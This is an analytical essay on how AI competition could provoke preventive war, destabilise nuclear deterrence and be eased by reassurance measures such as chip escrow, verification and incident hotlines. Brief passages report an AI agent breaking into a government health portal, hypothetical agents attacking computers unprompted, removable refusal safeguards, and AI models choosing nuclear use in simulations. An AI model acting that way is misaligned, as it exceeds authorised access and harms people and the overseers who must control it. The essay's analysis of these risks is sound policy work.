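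CNAS does not expect AGI to make its owner dominant automatically, because a state would first have to turn it into wealth and military power. Officials can therefore start planning preventive attacks without believing that the leader in AI will rule the world. Iran has already attacked data centres, striking Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States. However, it was attacking an enemy's infrastructure in wartime rather than trying to stop a future AI.

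### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely place for a war between the United States and China, and AI has given both countries another reason to care about it. China claims the island. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and deliberately leaves open whether it would fight to defend the island. Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

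The Taiwanese often call their chip industry a "silicon shield", because a war that stopped the factories would hurt everyone, including China. American export controls have weakened that shield. China already has trouble buying TSMC's best chips, so it would now lose less if production stopped, while American AI companies would lose their main supplier.

A Chinese leader who feared American AI might see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to slow its development without attacking American territory. But the AI chips already in the United States would keep working, so a blockade would slow the growth of American computing power without removing the existing lead. It would also badly damage China's own trade and might bring in the American navy.

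Seizing the factories would help China even less. They depend on Dutch machines, foreign chemicals and thousands of skilled engineers, and the owners or the Americans might disable the factories first. American leaders could still fear that China would capture the source of the best chips, and that fear might make them quicker to intervene.

TSMC is building factories in Arizona, which will gradually make the United States less dependent on Taiwan. A blockade would then do less harm to American AI, so China would have less reason to impose one. But a Chinese leader who wanted to use that leverage would have to act before it disappeared, which is the usual motive for a preventive attack.

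China wanted Taiwan long before anyone worried about superintelligence. If China blockaded the island, the United States might not know whether the goal was to take Taiwan or to cripple American AI. If the United States defended Taiwan, China would have similar trouble telling whether it was acting out of loyalty to a friendly democracy or to protect a lead in AI. Each side might respond as if the more frightening explanation were true.

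A war over Taiwan could also lead to attacks on AI that neither side would have made in peacetime, when the fear of starting a war is a strong reason to hold back. Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over the island. President Johnson's advisers reasoned similarly in 1964, when they ruled out an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear sites but were prepared to consider attacking them during a war.

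## Could beliefs about AI weaken nuclear deterrence?

The risk of nuclear retaliation gives the United States, Russia and China a strong reason not to attack each other. That reason holds only while each has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, and while both sides believe in it. AI could weaken the capability by helping a rival find the weapons, shoot them down in flight or block the order to launch them, and it could weaken the belief even if it did none of these things.

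### How much has to survive

Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. Russia and China also move some of theirs around on trucks, while the United States relies on submarines, bombers and missiles in hardened silos. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed one could not win in any meaningful sense.

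An AI that finds submarines can frighten the country that owns them even if it is too unreliable for a rival to risk an attack. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and a rival's AI has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. No sensible leader would attack on those odds, because there is about a 40% chance that at least one submarine would be left to fire back. But the government that owns the submarines would be terrified, because it has about a 60% chance of losing them all if the rival does attack.

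### A capability that need not work

Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn concluded in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (RAND, 2018) that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can actually do. They thought a nearly effective system for tracking missile launchers might be more dangerous than one that worked. They based the paper on three workshops in 2017, each with 15 to 19 participants from nuclear security, AI, government and industry.

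The argument runs in steps:

1. A government relies on weapons that its rival cannot find.
2. The rival acquires AI that might find them. The government cannot test this AI, and has little reason to believe what the rival says about it.
3. In a crisis, the government puts its forces on alert, sends submarines and launchers out of their bases, and perhaps allows commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital.
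4. The rival sees the movements, cannot tell a precaution from preparations for an attack, and raises its own alert.
5. Both governments now fear waiting, so a false alarm, an unauthorised launch or a deliberate early launch becomes more likely.

The AI could be useless and every step would still follow.

Deliberate early use of nuclear weapons seems the least likely of these outcomes. Firing first would not save a country whose enemy also has nuclear-armed submarines, so it would tempt only a leader already convinced that an attack was coming. But a careful government might raise alert levels and delegate launch authority even if it thought an attack improbable, and both steps make accidents more likely.

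Late in the Cold War, before modern AI, Soviet leaders feared a strike that would kill them before they could respond, and reportedly considered a system that would launch the surviving missiles automatically. According to Geist and Lohn, they seem to have chosen a less automated system called Perimetr, which would pass launch authority to officers in the field but always require a human to act. Rendall and colleagues think full automation might appeal to weaker states whose position is worsening.

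A state can also benefit from a rival's fear without attacking, because a government that doubts its deterrent may concede before a confrontation starts. Yuri Andropov feared this kind of "checkmate" in 1981.

In a shorter commentary, *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) cited Putin's speech to the students. They thought he might be the only leader to have put it so bluntly, but that other powers appeared to think similarly. Their evidence was that China and the United States had announced ambitious military AI programmes, which is about as weak as the evidence others offered at the time. Their nuclear argument does not depend on this evidence, because a government can worry about its submarines without believing that the leader in AI will rule the world.

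Later writers have mostly extended the argument. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) adds that leaders could have less time to respond to an attack. They have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and decide what to do, but gliding missiles that steer around radars, partly with the help of AI, could leave them less than ten.

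### Can AI find submarines?

Submarines are hard to find because the oceans are enormous and seawater blocks radar. Navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided. AI might help find them by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite searches for wakes.

Two recent technical assessments find little near-term danger to submarines from new detection technology. Eli Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, offers a real improvement, and a gradual one. He expects no serious near-term threat to submarine forces that can survive today. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, studied Chinese, Russian and American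 missile submarines and points out that their owners can use the same sensors and underwater drones to protect them. Winter-Levy reports that Stefanick expects such submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

Sanchez's wording leaves out forces that are already vulnerable, and such forces have existed. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The United States never used this advantage to attack, but Russian and Chinese admirals have reason to worry about American sonar.

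People who expect AI to speed up research dramatically are less reassured. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that AI-assisted research could change the balance by the mid-2030s, and OpenAI's hypothetical tenfold acceleration in submarine detection raises a similar worry. They doubt that anyone can forecast twenty years of detection technology if AI compresses a century of research into a decade, though they do not dispute what sonar can do now. Sanchez and Stefanick can offer little reassurance about such a long forecast if research accelerates that much.

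### Trucks, shields and orders

Missile trucks are easier to find. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives foreign analysts many pictures for training an AI to recognise them, and the United States probably already collects more satellite images than its analysts can look at. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) report in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that one company's 21 satellites can photograph a given place about six times a day, and that the company plans to raise this to as many as 30 times a day. Even then, the average gap between pictures would be 48 minutes, enough time for a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour to move 32 kilometres.

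Even if an attacker finds a launcher, it may still miss, because the launcher can drive away while the missile is in the air. In a RAND model that Geist and Lohn describe, destroying one launcher with submarine missiles that take ten minutes to arrive requires three warheads of 475 kilotons each, or five of 100 kilotons. Destroying a hundred launchers would therefore take 300 of the larger warheads. If the defender added 200 convincing dummies, the attacker would need 900. If fired from nearby, one or two nuclear cruise missiles per launcher could be enough. At very short range, even non-nuclear weapons might work, which would make the threat of an attack more believable.

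Missile defence is much further from working against a large arsenal. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but only if it were trained on realistic data, which adversaries have good reason to corrupt.

However, a weak missile defence becomes more useful after an effective first strike. pimpale's blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* notes that missile defence would let an attacker tolerate an imperfect strike. If a strike destroyed 95% of an enemy's 400 warheads, 20 would be left, and defences that stopped 80% of those would let four through. Those four could still destroy four cities, but a frightened defender may doubt that this would deter its enemy.

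The command system is the hardest part to judge. In November 2025, Winter-Levy thought hacking was the most plausible way for AI to threaten it, but an attacker could not rehearse on the real network without seeming to start a war, and disabling it would probably only delay retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which their commanders open if they conclude that Britain has been destroyed. Winter-Levy was speaking before the release of Mythos, so he may have underestimated the threat from hacking.

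Fetter and Sankaran stress that the same technologies can strengthen deterrence. For instance, a government could replace a few large early-warning satellites, which are easy targets, with swarms of small ones.

### What Russian and Chinese specialists fear

Geist and Lohn wrote that Russia and China appeared to believe the United States was trying to use AI against their nuclear forces. Russian analysts had debated for years in the military press how exposed their country was, and they tended to assume the worst about present and future American weapons. In the more recent journals that Puranen and Kukkola studied, writers express the same fear of a disarming strike and include AI among the things that might make it possible.

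Russia's weapons are better evidence of its fears than its articles, because they cost more. In November 2015 Russian television showed, supposedly by accident, a plan for a nuclear-powered underwater drone, now called Poseidon, that would carry a huge warhead to the American coast. Moscow also invested again in large missiles in silos. These might not survive an attack, so Russian leaders would be under pressure to launch them before American missiles arrived. Both choices make sense for a government that doubts its hidden weapons will stay hidden. But Moscow was worried mainly about American missile defence and precision weapons, and would probably have built much of this even without fears about AI.

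The evidence about China is thinner. Geist and Lohn report that Chinese planners were seriously alarmed because China, like Russia, relies on mobile missiles, but they describe no Chinese debate like the Russian one. They explain how the United States could have caused this alarm unintentionally. It wanted to track the launchers of a minor nuclear power, but Moscow and Beijing feared that the same technology would one day be good enough to use on them. China now has about 600 warheads to America's 3,700, according to AI Frontiers. With its smaller force, China has more to fear from an American first strike than Russia does.

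### Fearon's case for calm

James Fearon, whose work on bargaining explains why states might attack preventively, thinks that even superintelligent AI is very unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. He makes this case in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

Before nuclear weapons, Fearon argues, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so size and wealth mattered a great deal. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make invading it far too dangerous. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. AI could make a country much richer and its army much better without letting it safely invade a nuclear power.

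To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon argues that some obstacles to both would remain however clever the AI was. It could not predict a general's choice if the general tossed a coin in private, or calculate the odds of success for an untestable operation with thousands of steps. The defender also has many cheap countermeasures, such as using decoys, disconnecting its command system from outside networks, and printing tables of random codes. If the oceans became transparent, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal. If missile defence became perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities in advance, perhaps along drug trafficking routes.

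Geist has also become more skeptical that AI could enable a successful first strike. In a 2018 paper with Lohn, which was mainly about what governments might believe, he allowed that AI could help create real threats to mobile missiles and, in an extreme case, make nuclear war winnable. In a 2023 book that Fearon cites, he argued that no computer could combine sensor data well enough to make a complete first strike possible.

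Fearon says less about belief. He doubts that a leader would plan a first strike just because the odds of success had improved, but accepts that two governments might come to fear each other's first move in an intense crisis. His solution is to make nuclear weapons harder to attack, which he thinks is always possible. This is a good solution for a government with time and money, but several of his remedies would be frightening. For example, an American president would be alarmed to discover a Russian bomb hidden in Chicago, and a missile that needs no contact after launch cannot be called back. Fearon acknowledges that the arms racing needed to restore deterrence could also be dangerous.

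He is therefore probably right that AI will not make nuclear war winnable, at least while progress is slow enough for defenders to respond. But his argument does little to dispel Geist and Lohn's worry about what governments do when they are unsure.

### Would faster AI be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, agrees that uncertainty is the danger and concludes that AI should develop faster. In her chapter of the same collection, she argues that the riskiest time is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what rivals can do or where they would draw the line. The early nuclear age was similar, with crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quick and visible advance to AGI would shorten this risky period. AGI could also help leaders foresee how an adversary would interpret a blockade or a threat, and governments might agree on common methods for such forecasts without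 sharing their systems.

Kreps assumes that rivals can see test results, computing use and other signs of progress, and she admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by being open while its rival stayed secret. Her assumption looks weaker now that American companies are keeping their most powerful models to themselves. Rapid progress that rivals can't see would have the opposite effect from the one she wants.

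Geist and Lohn's workshop participants also placed the danger later than Kreps does. They agreed that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes something new possible, while people are still learning how well it works. AGI might produce many such moments in quick succession. Fearon's remedies also take time, because a navy cannot redesign its submarines in a few months. The fast progress that Kreps recommends would therefore undermine his reasons for calm. Her best point is that leaders might misread each other less if they could consult a good forecaster, but they would need to trust it, and each side would suspect a forecaster that the other had influenced.

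### What players do

AI Frontiers reports that in a King's College London study, AI models playing national leaders in simulated crises chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time. This is a good reason to keep such models away from launch decisions, but it is weak evidence of how people would act, since they have more to lose.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes a more useful wargame, in which 580 human players worked through a crisis between nuclear powers. The researchers varied whether a team could hack the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own was vulnerable. Players who feared for their own system showed no immediate urge to fire first, though some wanted to delegate launch authority or automate the response. Players who could hack the enemy posed the greater danger, because they trusted that ability too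 much and attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

The game was about hacking rather than AI, and its players knew that nobody would die. Still, the results support the middle of Geist and Lohn's chain better than its end, and suggest that a state's faith in its own technology may be more dangerous than its fear of a rival's. AI could encourage that faith, since leaders under stress tend to trust a machine over their own judgement and AI sounds confident even when it is wrong, as the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns. AI Frontiers doubts that any leader would follow an AI's advice against his own instincts, but that objection would not apply if he already wanted to strike and the AI agreed.

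## What could make states less afraid of each other's AI?

A frightened nuclear power can adopt Fearon's remedies, such as decoys and submarines in Lake Superior, on its own. Most other ways of reducing fear need the rival's help, and the right kind of help depends on the cause of the fear. If a government overestimates the rival's AI, better information can correct the mistake. If it has judged the AI correctly but fears how the rival will use it, more information about the AI will not help, and the rival has to make a promise that would be hard to break. A government may also mistake an accident for an attack, in which case it needs a way to contact the rival.

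A remedy for one kind of fear can be useless against another. In 1961 satellite photographs corrected the American count of Soviet missiles, but Washington could not learn from them what Khrushchev wanted. Similarly, a hotline would not reassure a Chinese leader who believes that the United States, once it has superintelligence, will bring down the Communist Party.

### Signals that are hard to fake

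Suppose an American president privately assures Xi that the United States will never use AI to threaten China's government. Political scientists call this cheap talk, because the assurance is easy to give and a president who planned to make such threats would give it too, just as Hitler gave Chamberlain false assurances about his intentions.

Suppose the United States keeps half of its AI chips in a country it does not control, and agrees that this country may destroy them if the United States attacks China. A president with no plans to attack loses little, because Americans can still use the chips remotely. A president who does plan to attack would lose half of America's AI chips just when he needed them. This arrangement is a costly signal, an action that sets back someone with bad intentions much more than someone with good ones.

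*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), the most detailed study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries about AI, includes a version of the chip arrangement. It covers how America could convince adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their existence. Patell and Guest call this "trampling". They doubt that AI will make such an advantage possible, but think that fear of it could provoke a preventive attack anyway. They argue that reassurance would serve America's own interests, since a war with China would be terrible even if America won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war.

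An expensive signal is not necessarily convincing. Patell and Guest show this by adapting a game that Fearon devised in 1997 to study threats. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a preventive war, and dominating China would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. China cannot tell which kind of government it faces, and will attack unless it gets a signal. A restrained government would spend up to 10 on the signal to avoid the war. An aggressive one would spend up to 110, because peace also gives it time to achieve dominance. It would therefore send any signal that a restrained government would, so China learns nothing from the spending.

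A penalty for breaking the promise works better. A penalty of 30 still leaves the aggressive government with 70 if it dominates China, but a penalty of 100 or more gives it no reason to try. China would not need to know which kind of government it faced, because both would keep the promise.

A state that broke its promise could damage its reputation or lose something valuable, like the chips. Patell and Guest think losing the chips would be the more reliable penalty, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and a country that dominated the world would have less reason to care what others thought of it.

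Both kinds of penalty face an especially severe form of the commitment problem. AI could make a country so rich and powerful that a penalty that looks enormous today becomes trivial. Intentions can also change. A president who doesn't want to dominate China may start wanting to once it becomes easy, or a successor may want to from the start.

### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest consider seven measures that the United States could start on without a major technical breakthrough, though the chip limits would still take years.

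| Measure | How it should reassure | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Regular talks reveal American priorities, draw attention to shared gains such as cures for diseases, and help officials learn whether adversaries believe them | Mostly cheap talk, but useful for negotiating stronger measures |
| Respect for other states' sovereignty in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI should behave | American models become more likely to refuse to help trample another state | A signal even if people can get around it, but nobody can yet guarantee that models will obey |
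| Limits built into chips | The hardware prevents AI from having the most threatening capabilities | The technology may need several years, and an AI without those capabilities could still do research that leads to weapons |
| Appointing people with a record of restraint | Adversaries trust the individuals who would make the decision | Weak alone, because the record may not be visible abroad and power may change people |
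| Rules for the government's own use of AI | Audits and public procedures make it harder to remove a model's safeguards | Adds a small cost to breaking the promise |
| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | More members of Congress learn about weapons developed with AI, and the Pentagon promises to use them only against aggressors | Could reassure, but could also reveal that such weapons are coming |
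| More congressional control over the use of force | A president finds it harder to order a first strike alone | Makes a promise more believable, if the law covers attacks that use AI |

Congress would have to carefully draft a law on the use of force. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress applied only to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an AI attack that took an afternoon and involved no soldiers. Presidents have also ordered air strikes on Libya, Syria and Iran without asking Congress first, and exceptions in the law on covert action could leave most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

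Nearly all these measures bind the government, but private companies build the AI. Patell and Guest think this matters less than it seems, because the government can buy what the companies make and foreigners may not see much difference between the government and the companies. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as evidence of American state power.

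Patell and Guest conclude that probably no single measure would be enough, but that several together might be. The measures are less independent than this suggests, because a president who had decided to break the promise could replace the restrained officials, rewrite the rules on using AI and invoke the legal exceptions, all in the same month. Combining measures works better when different people control them, which is a reason to prefer measures that involve Congress.

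The better argument for optimism is that China does not need to be certain of American restraint. In the earlier example, a state attacked if it thought a ruinous loss of power was more than about 38% likely. Suppose a Chinese leader thinks there is an 80% chance that AI can give a decisive advantage, a 70% chance that the United States will get it if so, and an 80% chance that it would then inflict such a loss on China. Multiplying these gives 45%, so he attacks. If American promises reduce only the last figure, from 80% to 60%, the result is 34% and he waits. But if he were already sure that the United States would get a decisive advantage, the same promises would leave him at 60%, and he would attack. These figures are invented, but Patell and Guest also conclude that reassurance is feasible while adversaries are unsure about such an advantage and very difficult once they are sure.

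### Chips abroad, weapons that cannot attack

Patell and Guest sketch three more drastic mechanisms for the most difficult case. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to any of them today, and they are not sure that it should.

The chips held abroad are a form of escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Money would work badly, because the United States could wait until it had its deposit back and then attack. Chips can stay abroad indefinitely, since their owner can use them remotely. It is still hard to decide how many chips would be enough. An aggressive government might also retake them by force, although it would have to strike the host country and its main target at the same moment, before the host could destroy the chips. Both sides would also have to trust the host country. China, for example, would have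 little confidence that the Emirates would destroy American chips on its behalf.

Active shields are weapons that work only in defence. A weapon might fire only if it detected an attack, or a missile might disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace. To be reassured, China would need to be sure that the restrictions were real and covered most of the American arsenal, and that nobody was building unrestricted weapons elsewhere. Both sides could also deceive a weapon that has to detect an attack. Its owner could fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy could hide a real one to keep it locked. A missile that only has to detect its location would be harder to fool.

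Under automatic degradation, a switch would cut the power to America's most important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a loose precedent, since UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. But an enemy that could fake evidence of a strike could use the switch to disarm the United States. America could also build new data centres without the switch.

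### When openness calms and when it frightens

A government that tells a rival how good its AI is takes a risk, even if it means no harm. The rival may find that its fear was exaggerated, but it may also confirm that it is behind and decide to attack while it can.

Suppose a Chinese leader thinks a ruinous loss of power is 30% likely, below the 38% at which he would attack. The United States then opens its laboratories, and what he sees will either lower his estimate to 0% or raise it to 60%, with equal probability. He would have waited if the laboratories had stayed closed, but now there is an even chance that he attacks. If he had started at 45%, he would have attacked with the laboratories closed. Opening them might then move his estimate to 0% or 90%, again with equal probability, which gives an even chance of preventing a war.

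Openness about AI is most valuable when a rival is already frightened enough to act, or when the AI's owner knows the truth is less alarming than the rumours. It is most dangerous when the rival is less worried than it should be, because what it learns could lead it to attack sooner. That can happen only if the rival still has time to attack and some chance of success, so a government might reasonably protect its data centres before showing them to anybody.

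Trying to reassure other states can also make them suspicious. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon suddenly tightened its rules on secret AI weapons or autonomous weapons, other countries might infer that it knew of a breakthrough. They think the benefit of tighter rules probably outweighs this risk, because a rule change would be weak evidence that America was about to gain a decisive advantage.

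American officials have been inconsistent about openness. *Nou acord între SUA și China pentru inteligența artificială* (Ion, 2026) reports that before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Bessent said it was very important for the world's two leading AI powers to become more transparent with each other. After the visit, Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He said the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

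Trump's figure is well above most published estimates for released models. He may have been counting unreleased models or boasting, and Beijing has no good way to tell which. The main drawback of openness is that it can frighten a rival, and a boast like this has the same drawback without letting the rival check the claim.

Governments can share testing methods at much less risk. Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Each country could then test its own models more carefully without revealing their scores. This would help prevent accidents, but would do little to correct mistaken beliefs about who is ahead.

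### A line for AI accidents

The United States and China have made the most progress on accidents. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that on 25 September, as Xi's visit ended, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The dialogue was to meet again by November. "Super Intelligence" is the American government's new term for AI in general.

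The channel does not seem to be working yet. The White House did not say when it would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose, according to the Greek site InfoCom. In November Bessent said the two countries were still setting it up. By early December neither government had announced whether it was in operation, according to *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc* in the Vietnamese newspaper Hà Nội Mới. The two sides had set 27 November for the next round of the dialogue, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported that month, but it is unclear whether that round took place.

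Opening a channel for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents would be easier than making it work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal, and Information Age reported that Australia's government did not hear of it until September. If even a US ally can go three months without hearing of an incident, Washington may have no warnings to send Beijing.

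Triolo thinks a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers without anyone's instructions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The victim's government would have to decide within hours whether the other country had attacked it.

A phone call alone would not prove that an AI agent's attack was an accident, because a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same thing. A warning is more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, since a deliberate attacker is unlikely to give up surprise. It is also more believable if the caller hands over records of what the agent did and helps to stop it. Some of those records could reveal how the model works, and Triolo expects that how long the channel for these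 calls lasts will depend on how well it protects such information.

Crisis calls also help only if someone answers them. In February 2023, after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore calls for Washington and Beijing to develop a "habit of talking" beforehand. The September summit may help too, because the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

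Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called on 5 December for crisis hotlines and incident reporting between the West and China. Wickham's *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger* quotes her as saying, "We need not agree on everything." Accidents are the easiest cause of fear to work on, because neither government gains from an unintended war. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough behind in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

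### What the three presidents agreed

Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first such summit. Their joint declaration has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war. None mentions AI. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

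Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable. That dialogue would be a natural place to discuss fears of AI that can find submarines or missile launchers. It would have little to build on, because the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) notes, and China has always refused three-way talks on reducing arsenals.

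Trump and Xi's agreement on AI was oral, and Russia seems to have had no part in it. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed guardrails for AI were good. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent told CNBC the two had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House put in writing that Xi and President Biden wanted humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

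An oral understanding is easy to deny and hard to check. It also leaves "major" and "involved" undefined, so a general who approves a machine's recommendations without reading them might count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under the pressure of war.

The same week Bessent made his remarks, the US government moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely. The two policies are compatible, since the one Bessent described concerns accidents and the chip rule concerns the American lead. But a Chinese official who already suspects the US of trying to contain China will probably give more weight to the chip rule, because it is in writing and costs American companies money.

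### Can a promise about superintelligence bind anyone?

Sceptics doubt that states would keep any promise once artificial superintelligence (ASI) arrived. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, quoted by Patell and Guest, hold that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". If ASI gave a state control of the world, no penalty would be large enough to deter it from breaking a promise, and no other state would be strong enough to impose one. Even an AI that refused to help attack China might help build a successor that would not refuse.

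Patell and Guest accept much of this, but reply that the sceptics overlook the possibility that states could build trust deliberately. Promises also may not have to last forever. If China expects to catch up within five years, it only needs to believe that American promises will hold for those five years.

Inspections of data centres could make a promise about AI easier to check. But China would need to know that America's known models could not or would not help America trample China, and that America had no secret models. The methods for checking a model are immature, and anyone with a copy of it can undo the training that makes it refuse at little expense. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that the model in use was still the one they had tested. Ruling out secret models might mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States. Inspectors could also learn how to build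 better AI, and Washington would be unlikely to allow that while it restricts China's access to chips. Verification can probably help with a narrow promise, such as not training a model above a certain size in a known building, long before it can prove that a state has no bad intentions.

Sharing the benefits of AI would give a rival more to lose from war. In the worked example, if peace also brought the weaker state medicines and economic growth worth a tenth of everything in dispute, that state would attack only if it thought a ruinous loss of power was more than 69% likely, up from 38% without those benefits. But this works only if the stronger state can't take the benefits back, so a published cure for a disease would reassure a rival more than a subscription to an AI model. In June 2026 the French lost access to Anthropic's newest models overnight, and China would expect no better treatment.

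If AI capabilities stayed balanced, no state would gain a decisive advantage, so states would not need to rely on promises. Hendrycks has argued for such a balance, and chips with built-in limits might one day enforce it. It would greatly weaken the motive for preventive attack, but it could make the race more reckless, since close rivals cut the most corners in several of the racing models. It would also require the United States to give up the lead that Trump, Bessent and Clayton have promised to keep.
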